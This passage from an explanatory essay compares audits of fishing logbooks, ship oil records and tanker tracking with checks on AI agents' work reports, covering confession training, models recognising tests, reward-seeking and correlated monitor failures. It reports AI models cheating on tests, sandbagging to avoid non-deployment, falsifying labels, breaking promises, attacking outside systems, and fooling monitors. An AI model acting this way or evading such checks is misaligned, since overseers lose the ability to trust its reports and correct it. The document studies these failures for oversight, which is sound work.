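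The tolerances leave room for some cheating. Stanley and colleagues describe a crew that leaves 5% of its fish out of the logbook and dumps another 5% before landing, knowing that both audits would allow it. If every crew did this, the true catch could exceed the reported one by 10% or more. To test for this, the researchers used the randomly chosen hauls to estimate the fleet's total yelloweye catch. The estimate closely matched the official total, but its margin of error was about 30% either way, so on its own it can't rule out a 10% excess. The direct comparisons are better evidence, because widespread cheating of this kind would have made the logbook totals lower than the video counts, and the dock counts lower than the logbook totals.

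It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the audit, because the same reform introduced individual quotas for much of the fleet, let boats trade quota between sectors and required crews to keep all rockfish, so crews could now sell fish that they would once have had to throw back. Also, 6% of trips that year had no video review. Gravelle later checked whether the reviewed hauls were representative and concluded that the assumption of random selection was sound. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Groundfish Integrated Fisheries Management Plan 2024/25* (2024) still requires monitoring of every commercial groundfish trip, at sea and at the dock.

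Australian data allow a cleaner comparison of logbooks before and after cameras. In July 2015, Australia's fisheries authority put cameras on boats in two fisheries, a longline fishery for tuna and billfish and a gillnet fishery for sharks. It aimed to audit 10% of each boat's hauls and told crews how their logbooks compared with the footage. *Changes in logbook reporting by commercial fishers* (Emery, Noriega and colleagues, 2019) compared logbooks from the first two years with those from the previous six, using only boats that had fished in all eight years.

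| What crews reported | Before cameras | With cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Tuna fishery, per 1,000 hooks: | | |
| Target fish kept | 19.3 | 19.7 (no significant change) |
| Target fish thrown back | 0.70 | 1.37 |
| Unwanted species thrown back | 3.11 | 6.88 |
| Turtles | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Seabirds | 0.0006 | 0.0054 |
| Gillnet fishery, per 1,000 metres of net: | | |
| Dolphins | 0.0002 | 0.0022 |
| Seals and sea lions | 0.0001 | 0.0012 |

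The first row is a rough control. Officials already verified the fish that crews brought ashore, so crews had little chance to misreport them, and those reports hardly changed. Reports of fish returned to the sea, which only the crew had seen, roughly doubled. Reported encounters with turtles, seabirds and marine mammals rose six- to twelvefold.

Turtles, seabirds and dolphins breed too slowly for population growth to explain a rise this large in two years. Earlier evidence also points to under-reporting. In an Australian sardine fishery, crews had reported only 3.6% of the cases in which observers saw nets encircle dolphins. Emery and colleagues therefore attribute the rise mainly to better reporting, though they can't exclude changes in where the animals were or in how individual boats fished.

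Crews seem to have responded to what the authority asked for. In the gillnet fishery, where the authority had emphasized reporting dolphins and sea lions, reports of these animals rose sharply. Six months after the cameras arrived, managers told the same crews that they would tolerate incomplete records of discarded fish, and reported discards rose only for the target species.

Cameras alone may not make crews report honestly. In a trial in Palau, boats with cameras reported about the same catches and discards as boats without them. Nobody there randomly audited the logbooks or gave crews feedback, although crews could in theory have been punished. The Australian programme had audits and feedback but, at that stage, no general scale of penalties for inaccurate logbooks. Two fleets are too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that crews care more about whether somebody audits their logbooks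 than about whether a camera is running.

The authority can also set a higher audit rate where an omission would do more harm. According to EM4Fish's *Australia’s Perspectives on the Benefits of Electronic Monitoring*, reviewers in Australia check at least 10% of each boat's hauls, and at least one haul per boat each month, but in areas important to sea lions they check all gillnet footage for protected species.

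### When the false record is the offence

An authority may know that a record is false and still be unable to punish the act it conceals. Ships produce oily waste in their engine rooms, and international rules require crews to treat it before discharging it and to log each operation in an oil record book. To save time and money, some crews pump untreated waste into the sea, sometimes through an improvised bypass called a magic pipe, and leave the discharge out of the book. Crews of foreign ships usually do this on the high seas, where the United States has little power to prosecute illegal discharges.

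American prosecutors bring charges over the false record instead of the discharge. When a ship enters a US port, its crew must have an accurate oil record book aboard, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *United States v. Jho* (2008) that this duty applies even if the discharge took place outside US waters. Prosecutors therefore don't need to catch the ship discharging oil.

MSC Shipmanagement and the owner of the container ship *MSC Samira III* recently pleaded guilty to concealing illegal discharges of oily waste, and a court ordered them to pay a combined $1.75 million (Schuler, 2026, *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges*). Each company admitted two counts (The Maritime Executive, *MSC Shipmanagement and HK Shipowner Plead Guilty in MARPOL Case*).

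The US Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships also lets a court award up to half of a fine to people whose information led to the conviction. A $1.75 million fine under the Act could bring an award of $875,000, a very large sum for a junior engineer who has seen the bypass and knows what the book should contain.

Informants add a second way of getting caught, because anyone who knows might talk. In the opening example, the crew had a 9% chance of being caught by an audit. Adding an independent 20% chance that somebody aboard will talk raises the total to about 27% and lowers the penalty needed from $556,000 to about $184,000.

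For AI agents, the nearest equivalent may be to reward one model for exposing another's false report. This would work best if the two models were not copies of each other, since a ship's engineer is useful as an informant only because the engineer and the captain want different things.

### A discount for those who report themselves

Someone who has broken a rule may have little reason to admit it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that an authority can encourage admissions without weakening deterrence if it charges people who report themselves slightly less than they could expect to pay, on average, by keeping quiet.

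Suppose the fine is $600,000 and the chance of getting caught is 9%. A crew that falsifies its record and keeps quiet loses an average of $54,000 in fines. If the authority charges $53,000 to any crew that comes forward, a crew that has falsified its record does better on average by admitting it. But $53,000 is more than the $50,000 the crew gains by falsifying the record, so doing so still doesn't pay.

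Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it doesn't have to catch people who report themselves, and people who dislike risk can swap a small chance of a ruinous penalty for a certain, moderate one.

The discount can't be too generous. If the authority charged only $10,000, a crew could falsify the record, report itself and keep $40,000. The scheme also relies on the threat of audits. If the chance of being caught fell to 1%, the expected fine would be $6,000, and nobody would pay $53,000 to avoid it.

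### Rewarding a model for confessing

OpenAI has tried a more generous scheme with AI models, in which an admission carries no penalty. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

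During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer. If the model cheats on a task and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives a further reward for the admission.

This rule would work badly for a ship's crew, because they could cheat without penalty. Confessions neither increase nor reduce the incentive to cheat. OpenAI accepts this because confessions are meant to reveal misconduct, not to prevent it. A developer who used them to lower the reward for the main answer would discourage cheating but also give the model a reason to hide it. The developer can instead use what the confessions reveal to fix the task or the grader, so that cheating no longer earns a reward.

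The reward model that scores confessions can make mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it with false denials. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, give the condition under which honesty still wins. If both kinds of confession earn the same reward when the judge accepts them, it is:

*p*(the judge accepts an honest admission) > *p*(the judge accepts a false denial)

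Suppose a coding task is so hard that a model has a 10% chance of solving it properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Trying to fool the tests then gets more reward on average. When the model is then asked whether it cheated, a false denial might also have a 50% chance of success. But if the model admits it, it can point to the line of code that fools the tests, and the judge only has to check that line. If the judge accepts such an admission 90% of the time, admitting it gets more reward on average than denying it, even though the judge is easy to fool.

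Barak and colleagues expect the condition to hold most reliably for flagrant misconduct, which leaves the clearest evidence. It should also hold for many overclaims in work reports. If an agent skipped 85 files, it can name them, and a judge with the tool log can immediately confirm that they were skipped. The condition is less likely to hold for a vague fault, such as reading a document carelessly, because neither an admission nor a denial is easy to verify.

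Developers don't need to tell the judge in advance whether the model broke a rule, so they can train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as on special tests of honesty. This makes the method much easier to scale.

### How well do confessions work?

OpenAI tested its model on tasks designed to provoke misconduct, such as cheating on tests, ignoring instructions and deliberately underperforming. On average across these tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time.

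The 4.4% is a share of all runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model had broken instructions in half of the runs, and 22% if it had done so in a fifth of them.

OpenAI tested the argument about weak judges in a separate experiment. It trained a model to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and used a weaker model that was bad at counting to judge both the texts and the confessions. The model being trained learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that was supposed to have 12 words, whether or not it did, and the judge noticed fewer and fewer of the failures. But the confessions improved, even though the same weak judge scored them, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

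This is encouraging, because overseers will often have to judge models more capable than their own tools. But a wrong word count is among the easiest faults to verify once somebody points it out. The researchers also didn't repeat the experiment without confession training, so it doesn't show how honest the model would have been without that training.

There is some reason to think GPT-5 Thinking would have been fairly honest without special training. Before that training, it already confessed well when simply asked to, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions when they looked through its mistaken confessions from that stage. If there was little dishonesty to remove, the training may mostly have made confessions more thorough. That is useful, but it is little evidence of how the training would affect a model that deliberately hides something.

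Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it much more likely to say plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. The training had little effect on its confessions when it had behaved well.

The results appeared to get worse on one test, in which the model was told that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. That motive matters most to an overseer who wants to know whether a false report was strategic.

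### Other ways of training models to report themselves

Self-report fine-tuning trains a model on examples in which it admits a mistake in its previous answer. In the first experiments, models that learned to admit simple factual errors also became more willing to admit hidden objectives. But the researchers had also trained those models to give wrong answers half the time. When they left that step out, self-report fine-tuning had almost no effect, because the models were already honest about such errors.

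A team at Anthropic found that training of this kind raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five new settings, three of which used models the team had trained to lie. The team also tried to create a special output used only for honest statements, similar to the idea behind confessions, but none of its attempts did better than training the model to be more honest in general. This gives some reason to doubt OpenAI's approach, though OpenAI used a different kind of training on a stronger model, so the special output may still be useful.

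The other method trains an agent to raise an alarm while it is misbehaving. Researchers took about 400 pairs of examples in which an agent had secret instructions to do something harmful alongside its normal job. They added a call to a reporting tool at each harmful step, then trained models on the edited examples. Across 15 new test environments, the share of runs in which an agent completed the harmful task undetected fell from 56% to 6% for GPT-4.1 and from 41% to 9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents almost never raised an alarm on harmless jobs.

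An alarm during the job is more useful than a confession afterward, because the operator may still be able to stop the harm. It also doesn't require a second round of questions. But the agent has to call the tool without being asked, whereas the operator asks for a confession directly. Agents reported themselves less often when prompts described the harmful task as routine work.

The method seems to have worked on kinds of misconduct not used in training. In some tests, the agent received no harmful instructions but was allowed to discover that an executive planned to replace it and that it could blackmail him. The trained agents reported themselves more often in these tests too. But giving untrained agents the same reporting tool sometimes made them behave worse, perhaps because its description mentioned scheming.

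### What self-reports are likely to miss

Nearly all this evidence comes from misconduct that researchers provoked by giving models harmful instructions, impossible tasks or a reason to cheat. They had little choice, because they can't measure how often a model admits misconduct without knowing when it occurred. But a model that cheats because it was prompted to in a test may have no particular reason to hide it. High confession rates in these tests may therefore not carry over to the hardest case for an overseer, an agent that misreports its work to protect some aim of its own.

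A model also can't confess to a failure it hasn't noticed. OpenAI attributes most of the missing confessions to this and to unclear instructions. The model that approved a faulty proof in Smyth and colleagues' test might sincerely confirm in a confession that it had checked every line. Confessions therefore help most with falsehoods the model knows about, and an overseer still needs the tool log to catch the rest.

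The format of the confession also limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues point out that a model might answer all their questions honestly and never mention a problem they didn't think to ask about. A reasoning trace can reveal such a problem because it isn't limited to fixed questions. In OpenAI's tests of whether a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the trace. But confessions also worked when the model wrote no trace, and they may be more useful if traces become harder to read.

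A confession is also a report by the agent about itself, so somebody has to check it. As in the British Columbia audit, an operator could collect a confession after every job and compare a random sample of them with the tool logs. If they agree closely enough, the operator would have reason to trust the rest. The sample would have to include jobs in which the agent confessed to nothing, because any false denials would be among those.

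### What takes the place of a fine

A model has no money to lose, so the closest thing to a fine during training is a lower reward. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a convincing report of success and 0.3 for an honest report of failure. A false report then gains 0.7 points. If the developer audits 10% of reports and detects 90% of the false ones it audits, the penalty has to exceed about 7.8 points to outweigh that gain on average. If it audits every report against the tool log, which software can easily do during training, a penalty of 0.8 points is enough at the same detection rate.

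A training penalty works differently from a fine. A captain who hears about a fine can decide to follow the rules. A training penalty adjusts the model's parameters to make the penalized kind of output less likely, even if the model doesn't know about the penalty. But the penalty applies only to falsehoods that the grader detects, so a model may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to report honestly.

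Training has usually stopped by the time a model is in use, so a penalty for one false report doesn't by itself change the next. Shkolnikov's simulated traders responded to what the manager knew, so warning an agent before it writes its report that someone will compare it with the log might still have some effect, though perhaps not a reliable one.

People and companies do respond to money. A customer's contract could require the company supplying the agent to pay a penalty for each false work report an audit finds, or to pay for a full review when too many reports fail. The company would then have a reason to train its next model to make fewer false reports. The deterrence condition applies to the company much as it does to a shipowner.

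Part of the British Columbia penalty also works regardless of what the agent wants. When a logbook fails the audit, reviewers can use all the footage to replace the false record with a better one, and an observer can watch the next trip. Likewise, when an agent files a false report, its operator can have the whole job checked, keep the agent from working unsupervised and withdraw its permission to change important files. These measures don't have to hurt the agent to work, because they limit the damage that the next false report can do.

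## How agents change once they know the check

Audits and penalties give people a reason to report honestly, but they also give anyone who wants to mislead a reason to do it through signals the audit doesn't cover. Criminologists call this displacement.

Displacement can make a check look more successful than it is. Suppose 100 tankers are hiding port calls, 80 by switching off AIS and 20 by broadcasting false positions. Insurers start to question every long gap in a tanker's AIS record, and a year later only 40 of the 80 still switch off AIS. The other 40 may have stopped hiding port calls, or they may have started broadcasting false positions, which are harder to notice. The count of tankers with gaps would be the same either way, so investigators need another record, such as satellite radar, to find out which happened.

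### From silence to false tracks

According to *Evolution of deceptive shipping practices* (Domballe, 2024), an advisory issued on 14 May 2020 by OFAC, the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, shaped many companies' checks on shipping. Ships still commonly switched off their tracking signals two years later. In March 2022, Insurance Journal (2022) reported data from the analytics company Windward that showed ships stopping their signals, mainly in or around Russian waters, at more than double the previous year's average of 14 a week.

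Reports of false tracks then became more frequent. In December 2022, analysts identified the first Russian-flagged tanker known to broadcast false positions. By May 2023, SkyTruth was describing an alarming increase over the previous few years, and its examples included the four tankers in the Black Sea. Lloyd's List reports that false tanker positions used to be infrequent but are now more common and harder to spot. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* records a marked rise in 2025.

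OFAC's *Guidance for Shipping and Maritime Stakeholders on Detecting and Mitigating Iranian Oil* (2025) treats long gaps in a ship's tracking signal in high-risk waters as a reason to investigate. It also warns of "increasingly advanced data manipulation" alongside older tactics.

This order of events fits displacement, and some writers on the trade explain it that way. Nautilus' *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide* (2024) says that a ship that goes dark makes it obvious something is going on, while a subtle false position may go unnoticed. GeoGarage's *Advanced spoofing hides Russian oil* (2025), a repost of a Lloyd's List article, says directly that regulatory scrutiny encourages more advanced deception.

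The causal evidence is weak, however. None of these accounts compares tankers that faced more scrutiny with similar tankers that didn't. SkyTruth suggests another cause, the spread of transmitters that make falsification easy. Lloyd's List Intelligence points to growth in the shadow fleet, the older tankers that carry sanctioned oil. Analysts have also become better at finding false tracks, which would raise the count even if the true number stayed the same.

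Some ships still turn off AIS as well as falsifying it. Lloyd's List has followed tankers that do both in one bay in Russia's Far East, and the number of long gaps in the Baltic rose sharply after 2022. The Treasury's earlier warnings had already named both disabling and manipulation, so falsification didn't begin as a response to them. Scrutiny of gaps probably encouraged some operators to add falsification, but we can't tell how many from the dates alone.

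Fishing boats offer a rough comparison. Most industrial fishing vessels are missing from public tracking, and Nautilus attributes this almost entirely to AIS being off, with hardly any falsification. Most fishing boats can switch AIS off without penalty, so they have little reason to invent a track. Displacement would predict this, although fishing boats differ from tankers in many other ways.

OFAC now advises flag registries to check suspicious ships against Long-Range Identification and Tracking, a separate system whose data go to governments. A ship that has switched from turning off its AIS to broadcasting false positions may still show up in that data.

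### Trips with an observer aboard

People may also behave well only while someone is watching. Fisheries authorities put observers on some boats to record what crews catch and throw back, then use those trips to estimate the total for the whole fleet. They can't afford an observer on every boat. A crew with an observer aboard may fish in different waters, make a shorter trip or throw back fewer fish. This is the observer effect, and it biases the estimate for the fleet:

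Error = (1 − *c*) × (*m*ₒ − *m*ᵤ)

Here *c* is the share of trips with an observer, *m*ₒ is the average amount thrown back on those trips, and *m*ᵤ is the average on the others. Suppose observers cover 20% of trips and record an average of 100 kg, while crews without an observer throw back an average of 150 kg. The true average is 140 kg, so an estimate based on the observed trips is 40 kg, or 29%, too low. Ten years of data at the same coverage would narrow the margin of error around 100 kg, but the estimate would still be 40 kg too low.

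Measuring the effect is difficult because nobody records what crews throw back when no observer is aboard. Researchers can instead compare trips with and without observers using records kept for every trip, such as its length, its VMS positions, and the weight and species of the landed catch. The authority also has to assign observers at random. If observers mostly sail on large boats that fish far out, their trips will look different even if no crew changes its behavior. Comparing successive trips by the same boat removes much of this problem, but two trips with identical landings can still differ in what the crew threw overboard.

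Reported discards rose sharply under the Australian camera programme, which suggests that crews may adjust a great deal. But this was a change in what crews wrote down, so it isn't direct evidence of the observer effect, which concerns what they did.

British Columbia's audit avoids much of the bias because the crew can't know in advance which hauls will be reviewed. The reviewed hauls should therefore resemble the rest.

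Tests of AI models are more like trips with an observer. A developer may run a few thousand tests on a model that will later do millions of jobs, so *c* is close to zero. If the model can recognise the tests and behaves differently in them, the developer's estimate will be off by nearly the whole difference.

### Models that recognise tests

Many models can tell a test from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, including chats and coding sessions. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. For each model, they used up to five questions from a set of 20, choosing those that best drew out its ability to distinguish tests from real use.

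The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Random guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three proprietary families, the newest model scored highest.

These scores depend partly on which models wrote the real conversations. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more lifelike than those by GPT or Gemini models. The writer's identity accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings, when it should have accounted for none. Li and colleagues recommend taking the real conversations from the same family as the model being tested, or correcting the scores statistically.

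The researchers asked the models directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested.

Some models mention, without being asked, that they are being tested. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a near-final version before release. In 41.1% of samples, Astra's reasoning trace mentioned that the model was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

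In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra may be far more honest, or it may have recognised more often that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

Researchers still disagree about whether models behave differently when they recognize a test, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the conflicting results. In one study, adding remarks about being tested to the traces of open models had little effect on their answers. In others, such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests and made models take fewer covert actions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that altering models' internal representation of being tested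 also changed their compliance with harmful requests. The effect probably depends on the model and the task.

A model that believes it is in a simulation may behave worse, taking risks because it expects no consequences. The AI Security Institute found that Astra sometimes attacked outside targets in simulated security exercises, and often considered in its trace whether the targets were simulated. In earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, then went beyond their permitted scope. So a model that behaves badly in a test won't always do so in real use, but it may if it mistakes real use for a test.

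### Correcting for recognition

One remedy is to make tests out of real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each continue from there. Another model simulated the results of their commands. When a judge saw Astra's continuation next to the original, it picked Astra's as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

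OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. But Astra's trace showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only the tasks where neither model's trace showed these signs. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so the recognition visible in the traces doesn't explain the improvement.

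A model that recognizes a test without saying so might still behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how safety tests work. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test, so dropping the cases where a model mentions one would not correct for this.

Another approach is to check the tests a model passed. OpenAI has a second model read the traces from those runs and flag any where the good behaviour seems to follow from reasoning about oversight, so a developer can discount those passes. OpenAI acknowledges that the second model is interpreting the trace, which doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

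### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

Training can make a model's behaviour depend on who is checking. A model rewarded by a grader may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, rather than what the developer intended. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this model acts the same as one that learned to do the task as intended, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

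Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and developers who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and developers who want the task finished at any cost. The documents never described how a model had behaved, so neither copy could imitate an example.

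Describing only the grader's wishes would not have worked. A model that learns that graders like a certain style may adopt it because it infers that users like it too. Setting the grader against the developers removes that explanation. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

Gap = *R*(grader wants X, developers want Y) − *R*(grader wants Y, developers want X)

*R* is the share of runs in which the copy does X. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows the developers. For coding style, the researchers compared the two rates in log-odds so that they could still detect a change in a habit already close to 0% or 100%.

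They first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the job.

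| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents as it did after seeing the ones about finishing the task, so those documents didn't make it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its conduct. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

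The gap also grew on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. When the researchers left out the grader and set users, leadership and an invented EU law against one another, the results changed little during training. This suggests that the model had become more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to any authority it had read about.

Training that rewards cheating on tests seems to have a similar effect. On one choice of coding style, an open model favoured the grader by 33 percentage points before it learned to cheat and by 86 points afterwards. For a second open model, Kimi K2.5, the figure rose only from 2 to 15 points.

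The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The released o3 also had safety training, so 87% does not estimate how often that version breaks promises. And training on invented documents may change a model in ways besides its beliefs about graders. The result is still a serious warning that a model may report honestly on its work during training because it expects the grader to reward honesty, and then stop when it does a job it thinks nobody will grade.

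Signs that a model is aware of a grader don't always appear in its output. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes (single attempts at a task), though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned a grader.

### Changes that nobody intended

The main difference from shipping is that training can change a model's conduct in a single run without anyone, including its developer, intending it. Tanker operators chose to falsify their positions, and the practice spread over several years.

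Astra's reasoning traces are a recent example. OpenAI measured how well models follow instructions about how to write their traces, because a trace is less trustworthy evidence if the model can shape it at will. Among traces of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens), Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. This ability grew during training, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct grading pressure on the traces. OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

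Penalising a model for what its reasoning trace reveals can teach it to reveal less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also raises this danger.

A change in training also reaches every copy of the model at once. When a few tankers start broadcasting false positions, investigators can study them before the practice spreads, but a new model may serve millions of users on the day of its release. However, developers, unlike shipping authorities, can save versions of a model throughout training and go back to find out when its conduct changed, as Højmark and colleagues did.

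### How oversight may weaken

The AI Security Institute looked at these risks together in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026). The report draws on a review of the research and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profit groups and universities. It identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. The table gives some of the main ones.

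| What overseers rely on | How it may weaken |
|---|---|
| Reasoning traces | Models do more of their reasoning internally |
| Tests before release | Models recognise the tests and adjust their behaviour |
| Memories stored as text | Agents store memories in forms people can't read, or keep learning between jobs |
| Activation probes | Training changes how a model represents the concepts that a probe looks for |
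| Training for honesty | The honesty doesn't carry over from training to real use |

The report concludes that current methods work fairly well but depend on features of today's models that are likely to disappear, and that newer methods aren't ready to replace them. Taylor's personal view is that overseers can usually catch today's models deliberately misbehaving, but that future models may be harder to catch. Several of these changes could happen together, and some might go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure them.

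The experts disagreed on several points, including whether models that reason internally will replace those that reason in text. That change would remove one of the strongest sources of evidence. Their dispute over monitoring actions matters for release decisions because, if such monitoring isn't enough to prevent harm, developers need better evidence before release that the model itself is well behaved.

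Another disagreement was about honeypots, staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. People who doubt honeypots can make a good argument from Apollo's results for Astra, because a model that often says it is being tested may resist the temptation for that reason. Replaying real tasks partly solves this problem, but those tasks contain fewer serious temptations.

The experts also disagreed about whether training a model to be honest or to make its reasoning clearer will affect how it behaves in real use. The o3 experiment gives some reason for doubt, since the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. But that version had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that training for honesty fails.

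### Keeping checks useful

Taylor and colleagues advise developers to keep their most informative and fragile signals out of training and use them as an independent check. For example, a developer might compare work reports with tool logs during training and lower the reward for each overclaim, but keep an activation probe and random human inspections out of training. Suppose the log comparison flags 20% of reports before training and 2% afterwards, while inspectors find about 15% of the reports they sample misleading both before and after. The model has then learned to pass the log comparison without becoming much more honest.

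If both figures fall, the model has probably improved, unless the two checks share a weakness. Two AI judges built on the same model, for example, might miss the same kind of misleading report. An output with a separate reward can also help, as when OpenAI's model became more honest in its confessions while it was learning to fool a weak judge of its main answers.

A developer that keeps a check out of training can't use it directly to correct the faults it finds. The developer can also easily break this separation by accident. If it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that triggers the probe least, it has selected for a model that avoids triggering the probe, even though it trained no version against it. The same happens if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the alarms stop. A developer could keep one check for regular use and another for a final inspection,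 and replace the final check once its results have influenced many decisions.

Varying the checks helps when the agent could otherwise work out which jobs will be checked. An operator can choose finished jobs at random, as the reviewers in British Columbia choose hauls, and change which records it inspects. But training with more varied graders may not solve the problem. Højmark and colleagues point out that working out what the grader rewards succeeds in many settings, so a model trained in more of them may still learn to do it.

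Developers need to test their checks whenever they change the model. They can mix reports they know to be false into the ones a check examines and count how many it catches. False reports written by people may be easier to spot than a model's own, so it is better to have the new model report on jobs whose outcomes the developer already knows, and see whether the check catches the false reports.

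## Combining checks and estimating what they miss

Every check misses some false reports, so overseers usually need more than one. If the checks miss reports independently of one another, the share of false reports that at least one of them catches is:

Share caught = 1 − (1 − *d*₁) × (1 − *d*₂) × … × (1 − *d*ₖ)

Each *d* is the share of misreports that one check catches on its own. Suppose AI agents deliver 10,000 work reports in a month, and 200 of them are deliberate misreports. Check A catches 60% of these and check B catches 50%. Check A misses 80, and check B catches half of those, so both checks miss the other 40.

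The formula works only if B is as likely to catch a report that A missed as one that A caught. If B misses every report that A misses, it adds nothing, and 80 escape. If the two checks miss entirely different reports, none escape. From the two detection rates alone, an overseer can conclude only that between 0 and 80 misreports got through.

### Checks that fail together

AI judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are this correlated, the second catches only about 40% of the first one's mistakes, whereas an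 independent judge with the same error rate would catch 92%.

Hossain and colleagues express this loss as an effective number of judges:

Effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from smaller open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

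Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the developer made almost no difference to how strongly errors were correlated. The leading models' errors were much less correlated with those of small open models (0.07), but the small models were also wrong much more often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find higher error correlations between models from the same developer, as well as between more accurate models.

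Asking the same judge to look again adds less than the formula for independent checks predicts. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model look for faults in code that had passed its visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings would have caught about 60% if they had been independent, but they caught 30%, and they also flagged 16% of the correct programs.

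Pairing two different kinds of check worked better. Dong planted faults such as swapped columns and mixed units in 140 data tables. Software that applied fixed rules flagged 92 of them, a model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. They would have flagged about 114 if the faults each missed were independent of those the other missed. In another test, software that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their records, but none of the 25 in which the log and the results file contained the same false number as the report. The model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the correct result from the code.

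Anthropic compared several monitors on three real incidents in which Claude models attacked outside systems during security exercises that should have had no internet access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. A monitor that read the model's reasoning trace would have missed this incident, because the trace repeatedly described the environment as a simulation and the monitor accepted that description. A classifier that judges each proposed action would have blocked it, but mostly failed on another incident that the trace monitor caught. Three incidents are too few to estimate either monitor's detection rate.

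### Estimating the total from the overlap

If two checks find many of the same misreports, there may be few left to find. Capture–recapture turns this idea into an estimate. Biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. Demographers combine two incomplete counts of a population in the same way, as *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete* (2026), an audit of rooftop solar registries, explains. The formula is:

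Estimated total = (number found by A × number found by B) / number found by both

Suppose check A finds 120 misreports, check B finds 100, and 60 are on both lists. B has found half of A's 120. If B also found half of all misreports, there are 200 in total. Together the two checks found 160, so an estimated 40 remain undetected.

The table shows what happens to the estimate if there really are 200 misreports but the overlap is different.

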